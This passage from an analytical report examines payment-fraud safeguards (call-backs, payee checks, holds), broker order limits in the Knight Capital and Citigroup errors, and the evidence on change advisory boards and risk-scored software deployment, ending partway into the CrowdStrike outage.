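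One company required two people to authorize each wire. The employee who received the false emails did not follow the rule and told unqualified subordinates to sign off on the wires. Covington's *SEC Report Calls for Better Internal Accounting Controls for Cyber-Related Threats* (2018) instead describes the subordinates as initiating the payments. In either version, the subordinates took orders from the deceived employee, so their involvement added no independent judgment. At another company, an employee misread the authorization policy as granting approval powers that it reserved for the chief financial officer.

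Software could have prevented both errors by refusing approvals from anyone without the right authority. It would not have stopped a deceived person who had that authority, and at two of the nine companies the chief accounting officer initiated the payments.

The SEC also found that many employees asked no questions about requests that were "clearly outside of the employee's domain", a phrase quoted in *Stop Payment* (Chabinsky, Rutta and colleagues, 2018). Business Insurance's *Nine companies lost $1 million or more apiece to cyber fraud* reports that one company sent 14 wires over several weeks, losing more than $45 million, and stopped only when a foreign bank uncovered the fraud. Another paid eight invoices from a false supplier, totalling $1.5 million, over several months. Each new payment was another chance to ask, but an employee who has accepted the story once has little reason to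 doubt it the next time, and the earlier payments make the later ones look normal.

The SEC brought no charges. Chabinsky and colleagues argue that cheap, readily available controls could have stopped the frauds, which is plausible given how crude many of the emails were. The investigation is weaker evidence of how well such controls work in general, because the SEC looked only at companies that had lost money, not at comparable companies where an employee followed the same rules and stopped the payment.

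### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reports, but put the doubts aside after a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other staff. Police said everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

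The South China Morning Post and other outlets report that the employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts within a week. The transfers totaled about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). Arup discovered the fraud when the employee raised the matter with head office. The company told Dezeen that nobody had compromised its internal systems, so the transfers came from an authorized employee using the company's accounts in the ordinary way.

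Hong Kong's security secretary told legislators in a June 2024 written reply, *LCQ9*, that police believed the thieves had made the video beforehand from public recordings of the chief financial officer. The victim did not interact with anyone on the video, so an unexpected question during the call might have exposed the fraud. The supposed officer gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message.

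A police superintendent told reporters that the apparent colleagues on the call had put subtle peer pressure on the employee, according to Tech Monitor. The thieves also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. The staff therefore received the same instruction from several apparent sources, all controlled by the thieves. A phone call to London before the first transfer would probably have prevented the entire loss.

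The government's account does not mention whether anyone else at Arup had to approve the transfers. The case therefore shows that a faked meeting can persuade one employee, but not that it deceived a second approver.

A similar fraud followed in May 2024, when an employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer and sent almost HK$4 million to a local account. The Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, to test the caller with questions and to verify requests for money with a phone call. Asking the caller to turn their head will become less useful as the software improves, but a call to a known number does not depend on noticing a flaw in the picture.

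### How much of the fraud uses AI

The FBI attributed a little over $30 million, or about 1%, of the $3.05 billion lost to business email compromise in 2025 to AI-generated emails and cloned voices, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Arup alone lost nearly as much in 2024 as the FBI attributed to AI in 2025.

The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures could be too low. They come from complaints, and victims can report the use of AI only if they know about it. An investigation may reveal a faked video conference, but an email written with AI looks like any other competent email. It may look more genuine than the emails in the SEC's cases, which often contained spelling mistakes that a careful reader could have caught.

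iTnews makes a related argument about investment scams, where the FBI tied $632 million out of $8.6 billion to AI. It takes the low share as a sign that most victims can't recognise the technology. That may be true, but the argument assumes that AI played a part in most of the scams, which is the thing in question. Some victims may also blame AI for a fraud that a person carried out unaided. The real share for business email compromise is probably above 1%, but the complaints give no basis for estimating how far above.

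### Calling back

The standard safeguard is to call the person who supposedly made the request, using a number already on file rather than one from the message. U.S. Bank tells its customers that this would stop nearly all such frauds, but it offers no data.

IRMI's *Fake Executive Scams* describes a failed scam in which a company president received an email that seemed to come from the founder's wife, asking for $150,000 to buy a painting for her husband's birthday. The president looked up the painting and confirmed that it existed, but this didn't show that the founder's wife had sent the request. The president thought the price odd and asked the chief financial officer to look into it. The chief financial officer called the founder's wife and learned that she had made no such request and that the account wasn't hers.

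*Policy Limit Doesn't Bar Claim for Loss From $1.7M Phishing Scam* (Claims Journal, 2019) describes a fraudulent wire transfer that went through despite two phone calls to check it. An employee named Lien received a fake email in her boss's name, then instructions from a man who called himself Leach. Wells Fargo put the $1.7 million wire on hold, and one of its fraud investigators called Lien to ask whether it was legitimate. Lien called Leach, who assured her that he had spoken to Nazarian, the executive whose approval mattered. She told the bank this, and it released the hold. She learned of the fraud the next day, when she spoke to Nazarian.

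The bank had identified the fraudulent payment and stopped it in time. But its investigator checked with Lien, who had already been deceived, and Lien checked with the thief's side. The investigator would have done better to ask whether Lien had heard the instruction directly from Nazarian, or to call Nazarian.

Proskauer's *California Court Holds Defendants Liable for Fraudulent Wire Transfer* (2025) describes a similar failure. The defendants in a lawsuit had agreed to pay a $475,000 settlement by check. A week later, someone posing as the plaintiff's lawyer emailed to ask for a wire transfer instead. The defendants' lawyers spoke by telephone with an accomplice posing as the law firm's head of finance. The court held the defendants liable for the loss.

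These cases reached a newsletter or a courtroom, so we can't tell from them how often call-backs succeed. But a call costs so little that it only has to stop an occasional fraud to be worthwhile. Suppose a call takes $10 of staff time and stops 80% of false changes to suppliers' bank details, and each false change would otherwise lose the company $123,000, the FBI's average. By the break-even rule, calling is worthwhile if more than about one change in 10,000 is fraudulent. For a company that handles 200 changes a year, that is one fraud every fifty years. If the typical loss is only a tenth of the average, because small losses are less likely to be reported to the FBI, the break-even rate is one fraud every five years.

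The calculation also suggests making the check when a supplier's bank details change. Such a change has no amount, so a system that sorts operations by value may place it in the lowest tier, although it redirects every later payment to that supplier. Many companies require a second approval above a certain sum, but Old National Bank's *Wire Transfer Scams* warns that fraudsters often ask for less and then repeat the request until someone notices. One call when the details changed would have protected all eight invoices in the SEC's supplier case, whatever their size.

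### Checking names and holding first payments

Banks have traditionally routed payments by account number. An employee of Lucky Star, which runs fitness centres, received what looked like a building contractor's invoice and wired $125,621.85 to the account listed on it. The number matched a Wells Fargo account that was not in the contractor's name, according to Dickinson Law's *After a Wire Transfer, That's Not Your Money Anymore* (2022). The payment still went through, and the fraudsters later sent the money abroad.

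A payee-name check compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns the payer if they differ. It would very likely have produced a warning for Lucky Star, because the payer knew whom it meant to pay. It does much less against a false executive, because the thief chooses the payee and can supply a name that matches the account, such as a shell company's. The thief can also explain a mismatch in advance, for example by claiming that the supplier now collects payments through a subsidiary. A warning that the payer can override stops the payment only if the payer has doubts.

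A hold on the first payment to a new payee works against both versions if someone uses the time to check the payment. In the Wells Fargo case, the hold ended when the wrong person gave reassurance. At Arup, if the five accounts were new to the company, a hold would have applied before any of the HK$200 million left, and the employee discovered the fraud just by asking head office. A hold of a day or two would not by itself have exposed the false supplier, because the real supplier took months to complain.

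A hold can catch supplier fraud only if the software also treats an existing supplier with a new account number as a new payee. Otherwise the thief benefits from the company's trust in the supplier, including any higher limit it has set for a long-standing one.

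## Automated limits on trading orders

A stockbroker whose computers send hundreds of orders a second can't hold each one for a manual check, the way a company can hold a payment for a day while someone phones the supplier. Instead, the broker's software checks every order against limits before sending it. Some limits are hard blocks, which stop the order and can't be overridden by the trader, while others are soft blocks, which show a warning the trader can click past.

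### The market access rule

American brokers have had a legal duty to apply such limits since July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced the duty as Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It covers any broker with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, whether the broker trades for itself or passes on its customers' orders. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the broker needs controls reasonably designed to:

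- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, judged singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- keep unauthorized people off the trading systems, and customers out of securities they may not trade;
- send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

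The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limit. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

SEC staff explain the details in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A broker may not send a bad order and then try to cancel it, because the exchange might execute it first. An order counts toward the credit limit when the broker submits it, not when it trades. This prevents the problem in the earlier example of a daily cap, where twenty simultaneous payments got past the cap. A broker may also divide a customer's limit among several exchanges, provided the portions don't add up to more than the full limit.

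The rule contains no figures, so each broker chooses its own limits and must be able to justify them. Once a limit has blocked an order, the broker may raise that limit if it records the reason. This means the firm can lift a hard block, but the trader cannot.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed amending Rule 15c3-5 in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), which would repeal a separate rule on trading at inferior prices. Rule 15c3-5 mentions that separate rule only in an exemption for brokers that route orders for exchanges, so its limits would probably not change.

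### One order through the checks

Suppose a fund wants to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each in a company with a trading volume of 2 million shares a day. The broker limits the fund to $30 million of orders a day, and the fund has used $12 million. The software does the following.

1. It confirms that the person may place orders and that the fund may buy this stock. If not, a hard block stops the order.
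2. It compares the price with the market. An offer to pay $500 a share would meet a hard block.
3. It checks the order's total value. Above $2 million there is a soft block, and above $20 million a hard one.
4. It compares the order with the stock's average daily volume. Above 10% there is a soft block, and above 30% a hard one.
5. It looks for identical orders in the last few seconds.
6. It adds the order to the day's total. If the sum exceeds the credit limit, a hard block stops the order.
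7. It sends the order to the exchange, and reports any resulting trade to surveillance staff.

The table shows what happens if someone at the fund types one or two zeros too many.

| Check | 10,000 shares | 100,000 shares | 1,000,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value | $500,000, pass | $5 million, soft block | $50 million, hard block |
| Share of daily volume | 0.5%, pass | 5%, pass | 50%, hard block |
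| Credit used | $12.5 million, pass | $17 million, pass | $62 million, hard block |

Three hard blocks catch the larger mistake, but the smaller one reaches the market unless somebody reads a warning. The broker can't easily fix this by lowering the hard limits, because other customers have good reasons to buy $5 million of shares.

Brokers also rarely send a large order all at once, because that would move the price against the customer. Software splits the "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends them gradually. A child order for 100 shares passes any sensible size check, so if the software sends far too many, only a limit on the total will stop it. The effect is the same as when a thief splits a payment, although here nobody is trying to evade the check.

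### Knight Capital's $2 million limit

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

In the preceding days, a technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that split and sent Knight's orders, but had missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't retest the code, which no longer stopped when an order was filled.

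When the market opened, 212 customer orders activated the old code. In about 45 minutes, the server sent millions of child orders, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a size limit on single orders would not have stopped them. Knight checked orders entering its servers but had no adequate check on the orders leaving them. A simple comparison of the two would have exposed the fault within moments. Knight's price cap did not help either, because it did not apply to orders received before the market opened, as these 212 were.

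Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion. At an even pace, that is about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within the first second.

The account also held other kinds of positions, so Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid stopping ordinary business. Even a $100 million limit would have ended the trading after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

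Instead, Knight depended on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that named the server software and the old code. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While orders were still going out, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run the old code too.

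The annual review had missed all of this. Knight's staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order-sending software failed. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one desk traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but did not look for the same weakness elsewhere. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because a drafting error made it confirm only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

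Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The case is strong evidence that a limit has to be able to stop orders by itself. Knight's $2 million limit would have been ample protection if it had done so.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Two British regulators, the FCA and the PRA (the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks), fined Citigroup's London trading business about £62 million in total for an error on 2 May 2022. The business had hard blocks that stopped orders, but it lacked the one it needed most. The accounts below come from each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024).

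A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader did check the total, but looked at a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, and the software had substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

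Next, a window appeared with 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks and the rest soft. It showed 18 lines at a time, so reading everything would have taken 40 screens. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The most useful soft block, for baskets above $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price, it showed only a message that the system could not find the basket's value.

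The trader then clicked "OK" in a final window that correctly showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Neither notice explains that last click, but habit is again a likely cause. In November 2020, according to the PRA, a trader on the same desk closed the same kind of window and said that traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits.

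### Where the orders stopped

The FCA traces the basket through Citigroup's systems.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on the order screen | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
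| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The notices give different totals for what got through because they measure it at different points. The $196 billion is what passed the hard blocks, while the $189 billion is what the trading system accepted. The FCA's press release accordingly puts the amount blocked at $255 billion, which adds the seven refused orders to the $248 billion. The trading system did not refuse those seven for being too large. Some data was missing, and some markets were closed for the holiday. (The final row is $1.4 billion lower than subtraction would suggest, perhaps because it leaves out shares already sold.)

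Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the remaining orders, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The damage could have been far worse if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the whole day. The trader chose it for reasons unrelated to safety, but it allowed almost 14 minutes to find the mistake, during which less than 1% of the accepted orders traded.

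The order screen's hard blocks limited each stock to $2 billion or 200 million shares, so a basket of 349 stocks could total almost $700 billion. Citigroup cut the dollar limit to $250 million three days after the error, but the same basket could still total $87 billion. A large basket needs a limit on its total value, just as a series of small payments needs a cumulative limit.

Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk used the same order software without the limit. The FCA concludes that a hard block on the total would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup added one in London, also at $4 billion, eleven days after the error.

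A $4 billion limit is still about 69 times the intended $58 million. If the trader had typed one extra zero, the $580 million order would have been under the new hard block's limit, and only soft blocks could have stopped it.

Citigroup already had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it covered only orders that traders sent straight to an exchange. These orders went through an algorithm, so they were exempt. According to the FCA, the block would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had applied to them.

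Citigroup also suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff widened the permitted move from 5% to 15% and did not review the limit again until after the error, more than two years later. On the day of the error, this control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA says it would have suspended more at 5%.

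### Who noticed

The trading system also sent 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each accepted order, because those orders were all above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave and had handed over eight minutes earlier to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. That desk saw the market falling, called colleagues and read the news to find out why, but did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own alerts.

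A different team watched for disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the other eight at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error about 15 minutes after entering it, while looking at a separate screen that showed the desk's overall risk. The screen showed a negative position of $800 million, growing quickly, when it should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion. As with the $81 trillion credit, somebody caught the mistake by seeing its effect on the balances.

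Citigroup's own auditors had warned in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks. In a system that quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum size about 985 times in just over a year without the approval Citigroup's policy required. Only 31 of those changes were increases, and the traders did not know they needed approval.

In January 2021, Citigroup's trading business asked its technicians to switch off checks that another system already performed. A software bug also switched off three others, including the one for duplicate orders. In May, Citigroup generated more than a million orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second, before technicians stopped them. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw nothing because disabled checks do not raise alerts. A firm can find such failures by regularly sending test orders that the checks should reject.

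### Hard blocks against soft blocks

In the Citigroup case, hard blocks on the order screen stopped 56% of the basket by value, and 646 soft warnings stopped none of it. These figures come from a single error. When a trader reads a warning and corrects a typing mistake, the public never hears about it, so the published cases make soft warnings, and to a lesser extent hard blocks, look worse than they are. Nobody publishes how many bad or good orders either control stops.

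The case supports using hard and soft blocks for different amounts. A hard block suits an amount that no honest trader would need, such as a $444 billion basket on a desk that was trying to sell $58 million. A soft block suits amounts that are unusual but sometimes correct, and it works only if the trader reads it. Citigroup could have replaced the 711 lines of its warning with one line giving the basket's total, and required the trader to retype that total before continuing. It could also have required a colleague to approve any basket above $100 million, although a colleague who saw the same faulty field might have made the same mistake.

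FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, recommends a version of this in the 2026 edition of its *Market Access Rule*. It advises firms to write down how staff should handle an order that triggers a soft block, record why they released it, and have a supervisor review the reasons separately. It also advises firms to test that hard blocks trigger, and to have a substitute ready when market data is missing. With a substitute price, such as the previous day's close from another supplier, Citigroup's trader would have seen a total in the hundreds of billions.

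### Limits too high to matter

FINRA's 2026 findings include limits that are unreasonable for the firm's business, limits that nobody can justify, and order types that firms exempt from their price checks. Some firms also raise a limit temporarily during the day and fail to lower it again, as Citigroup did for two years. FINRA reported largely the same faults in 2025 and had already complained about unjustified limits and unreversed increases in 2022. The problem has persisted, but these reports don't give the share of firms at fault, so they don't show whether it is growing.

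In 2026, a broker settled charges over market-access controls that included a loose limit on order size. According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, the broker's volume check blocked only orders above 500% of a stock's average daily volume, so an order for 10 million shares would have passed in a stock that trades 2 million a day. The broker later cut the limit to 30%. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* identifies the broker as TD Securities, which had taken over Cowen, and reports that until July 2025 it had no proper system for reviewing how traders overrode soft blocks.

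Cowen had settled with four regulators in 2023 over the same two faults. According to FindKnowDo, it told them it had fixed the problems or was working on them, but it had not fixed them. The new fine was $85,000, which is small for a large broker and may explain the lack of urgency.

Other brokers set even higher limits. One set volume limits of up to 5,000% and applied them only to orders above $1 million, according to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA and NYSE American Charges for Market Access Failures*. Morgan Stanley gave several hundred customers with different trading patterns the same standard limit, according to FX News Group's *Morgan Stanley to pay $1M fine for alleged violations of FINRA rules*.

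Barclays had left one system entirely outside its controls. In June 2019, that system let through orders 100 times larger than intended, and a trading desk exceeded its $4 billion capital limit by about $8 billion, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Barclays Capital for failure to apply market access controls*.

Brokers have a reason to set order limits too high. Customers complain when a limit that is too low delays their orders every day, but one that is too high causes no harm until someone makes a very large mistake. In the meantime, the broker can truthfully tell its examiners that the check exists. Examiners can find the problem more easily by comparing the largest order that would get through with the largest the customer has ever had reason to send.

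## Approval of changes to software and IT systems

Knight Capital's losses began with a faulty software deployment. IT departments try to prevent such accidents by sorting changes into risk tiers before applying them to running systems. A change might be new program code, a different setting or a replacement server. Unlike a payment, a change has no amount to sort by, so somebody has to judge how risky it is.

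CRM Curator's *Stop Approving Everything* describes the usual tiers of standard, normal and emergency changes. Suppose a bank's payment app waits two seconds for an answer from the fraud-scoring system, and an engineer wants to raise that to five.

- As a standard change, it follows a tested procedure that the bank approved once, in advance. The engineer makes the change and the software records it, but nobody reviews it individually.
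- As a normal change, it needs a request that includes test results and a plan for undoing it. A questionnaire gives the request a score for risk and impact. If the score is low, a colleague reviews it. If it is high, the request goes to a change advisory board (CAB), a group outside the development team that might meet once a week. The board approves the change, rejects it or sends it back, and picks a quiet time for it, such as 2 a.m. on Sunday.
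- As an emergency change, it can't wait, because the fraud-scoring system has slowed down and payments are failing. The manager on call approves it by phone, the engineer makes it within minutes, and the bank reviews the decision a few days later.

The change is identical each time. Its route depends on how familiar it is and how much harm a delay would do.

Companies differ in which changes they require manual approval for. In *Release Assurance*, a survey by the release software vendor LaunchDarkly, 40% of respondents needed manual approval only for some high-risk changes, 37% for most changes and 12% for all changes.

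### A million changes at British financial firms

The best data on how these tiers perform come from a 2021 FCA review of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. According to Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.6% of the changes caused an incident (13,767 incidents). The rate was 3.8% for major (high-risk or high-impact) changes and 1.5% for emergency changes.

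Major changes caused 2,600 of the incidents. These figures imply that major changes made up about 8% of all changes but caused 19% of the incidents. The firms were right to treat them as riskier, but four-fifths of the incidents came from changes not classed as major.

Incidents caused by changes also tended to be more serious than others. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that changes were the root cause of 7.4% of customer-facing incidents but 24% of high-severity ones. If both percentages describe the same set of incidents, an incident caused by a change was about four times as likely to be high-severity as one with another cause.

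Many of the firms relied on CABs to check major changes. The boards approved more than 90% of the changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism" (quoted in Johnston, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, 2021). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes the approvals as rubber-stamping, and notes that most firms had told the regulator they were confident in their ability to assess major changes.

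The approval rate alone doesn't show what share of bad changes a board stops. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes and approves 900, and 3.8% of those, or 34, cause incidents. If the 100 rejected changes were no worse than the rest, the board prevented about four of 38 incidents, or roughly a tenth. If all 100 would have caused incidents, it prevented 100 of 134, or about three-quarters.

Even a change advisory board (CAB) that rejects nothing may be useful. Engineers who expect to be asked for test results may run the tests first and drop a proposal that fails before the board sees it. The board may also notice that two teams plan to work on the same database on the same night. The FCA made a similar suggestion when it wrote that CABs might serve as "flight control" rather than assurance. But a bank that only wants to avoid clashes doesn't need a committee to approve every major change,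 since a shared calendar would prevent many clashes.

The firms sent their most complex changes to the boards, just as banks apply strong authentication to their riskiest transfers. Nobody knows how often those changes would have failed without review, so the higher failure rate of major changes does not show that the boards were useless. A firm could find out more by planting flawed proposals among those its board reviews, as the nursing trial planted errors.

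The low failure rate of emergency changes is harder to explain, because they get the least checking beforehand. The FCA speculated that staff are more alert to risk in an emergency, or that the rate is low because an incident is already open. If the second explanation is right, staff might be recording a botched repair under the existing incident instead of a new one, which would make emergency changes look safer than they are. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that firms could safely drop advance review.

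A board also can't review a change that never reaches it. Sweden's financial regulator fined Swedbank SEK 850 million (about $85 million) after an outage in April 2022. According to sysdesign-wiki's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), the bank had documented procedures for changes, but the regulator found that none of its controls had caught the deviation.

### What the DORA surveys found

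The strongest criticism of CABs comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google that surveys people who work in software. Its founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, wrote in their 2018 book *Accelerate* that approval by an outside manager or board is "worse than having no change approval process at all". In DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017, they found that teams that needed such approval delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, and that their changes failed no less often.

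That conclusion is about outside approval of every change. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on the book, reports that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. Teams with peer review, or with no approval process, did better. The book is therefore evidence against sending every change to a board, but it shows neither benefit nor harm from tiering approval by risk.

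DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) examined formal processes in which a board or senior manager must approve significant changes. Respondents with such a process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA again found no evidence that these respondents had lower failure rates, but it did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often.

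Yates points out in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* that when a board meets weekly, a change that took an hour to write may have to wait 168 hours for the next meeting. By then other changes have accumulated, and the company may release them all together. If ten changes each have a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%. Releasing them one at a time would not reduce the expected number of faulty changes, but each failure would affect only one change, and the engineers would know which one to undo.

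Surveys like these can show correlation but not causation. Companies often set up a CAB after a series of failures, so the failures may be the reason for the board rather than a result of it. A large bank with forty-year-old systems is likely to have both a board and slow releases. The link with speed also comes partly from how DORA measures performance, which includes the time a change takes to reach users, because waiting for approval adds to that time.

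The finding about failure rates is also limited by how coarsely the survey measured them. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that respondents estimated their firm's failure rate by choosing a band, and the lowest band ran from 0% to 15%. The FCA's rates for major changes and for all changes would both fall in that band. If a board halved a firm's failure rate from 4% to 2%, the firm's answer would not change. The survey could therefore easily miss a worthwhile effect at a well-run bank, though it could detect a large one at companies where a fifth or more of changes fail.

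Forrester, a research company, partly defends change management. In its research, sending all changes to a CAB did not correlate with failure rates or availability, which agrees with DORA. But effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. Forrester's *The New Change Management* argues that DORA tested whether approval should be centralized, not whether companies need a change process.

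DORA still holds its view. Its guidance cites the 2019 results, recommends peer review for individual changes, and advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. It lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake, so it too favours tiers. But DORA has changed how it measures stability. RedMonk (2025) explains that the failure rate did not fit well with the other measures, so in 2024 DORA added the share of releases that are unplanned fixes. This is another reason not to rely too heavily on the earlier finding about failures.

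DORA's recent reports focus on AI. The 2025 survey found that AI use was still associated with less stable software delivery (Google Cloud, 2025). *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) says that DORA, in its 2026 report on the return from AI, models a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6% after adoption. These results concern the volume and quality of changes and do not add to what was known in 2019 about who should approve them.

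### Peer review, tests and gradual release

In the arrangement that DORA recommends, a change goes through the following steps.

1. A colleague who knows the code reviews the change, and the system records the approval.
2. Software runs automated tests and rejects the change if any of them fail.
3. The system releases the change to a small share of machines or users, known as a canary release.
4. Software watches for errors. If there are none it widens the release in stages, and otherwise it restores the previous version.

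Peer review keeps the segregation of duties that auditors want because nobody can put a change into service alone, provided engineers can't release code by any other route. The reviewer also knows the code, which board members often don't.

Gradual release limits damage without anyone having to predict which changes are dangerous. Suppose a faulty change disables every server it reaches, and monitoring takes ten minutes to detect it. Releasing the change everywhere at once would take the whole service down for ten minutes, while releasing it to 1% of servers first would do a hundredth of that harm. The method helps less with a fault that appears only after a week. It also helps less with a fault that sends out payments or deletes records, because restoring the old version doesn't bring back the money or the data.

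Peer review is under strain as AI writes more of the code. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* uses the company's own monitoring data. In its 2026 figures, AI use is associated with a 441% increase in the median time a proposed change spends in review, a 51% increase in the size of proposed changes, and a 243% increase in incidents per proposed change. Faros sells software that measures engineering work, so it has an interest in the problem, and companies that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways. Still, one would expect reviewers to approve changes less carefully when the changes are larger and the queue is longer.

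### Scoring the risk of each change

Some companies now use software to pick the changes that need more scrutiny, much as banks score card payments. They do this partly to replace code freezes, which block all changes during busy periods. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a model at Meta that estimates how likely a change is to cause a severe incident. The model uses factors such as the number of files changed, the author's experience with them and whether the code belongs to a critical service. Meta holds the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix problems, and up to 50% around Black Friday.

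The researchers used past changes to work out how many severe incidents each threshold would have caught. They also compared Meta's model with several language models. The best of these was one they had trained on earlier changes and their outcomes.

| Share of changes held | Incidents caught if chosen at random | Incidents caught by Meta's model | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
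| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The scores are useful, since the riskiest 5% of changes caused almost four times their share of severe incidents. But more than 80% of severe incidents came from changes outside that top 5%, and to catch most of the severe incidents Meta has to hold half of all changes. An incident also counts as "caught" if the gate would have held the change that caused it. The engineer may wait until Monday and release the same change, which will still cause the incident unless someone has found the fault in the meantime.

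Amazon's Prime Video gets much better figures with a similar method. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas et al., 2026) reports that about 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents. Out of 2,000 changes, 100 would therefore be harmful, and at the measured accuracy the model would flag 79 of them, along with about six harmless ones. On public data from the Apache software projects, the model caught a larger share of the harmful changes, but about three in ten of its warnings were false.

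Part of the difference from Meta may come from how Kurup and colleagues chose their data. They kept only incidents they could confidently trace to a particular change, from the 40 software packages with the most such changes. They also tested the model by cross-validation, which can let it learn from changes made after the ones it is tested on. A company planning a similar gate would be safer expecting results closer to Meta's.

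The study's most useful result is that the structure of the code predicted harmful changes better than the size of the change did. A model given only the size of each change, such as the number of lines added, caught 61% of the harmful ones, and nearly half of its warnings were false. A model given only the structure of the code, such as its complexity, caught 78%, and 15% of its warnings were false. The number of lines is the closest equivalent to a payment amount, but it is a poor basis for assigning tiers.

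### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike had a strict process for changing its software, but on 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update by another route. Its main product, a program called a sensor, runs on customers' computers and looks for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company tested new versions of the sensor automatically and manually, then released them to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

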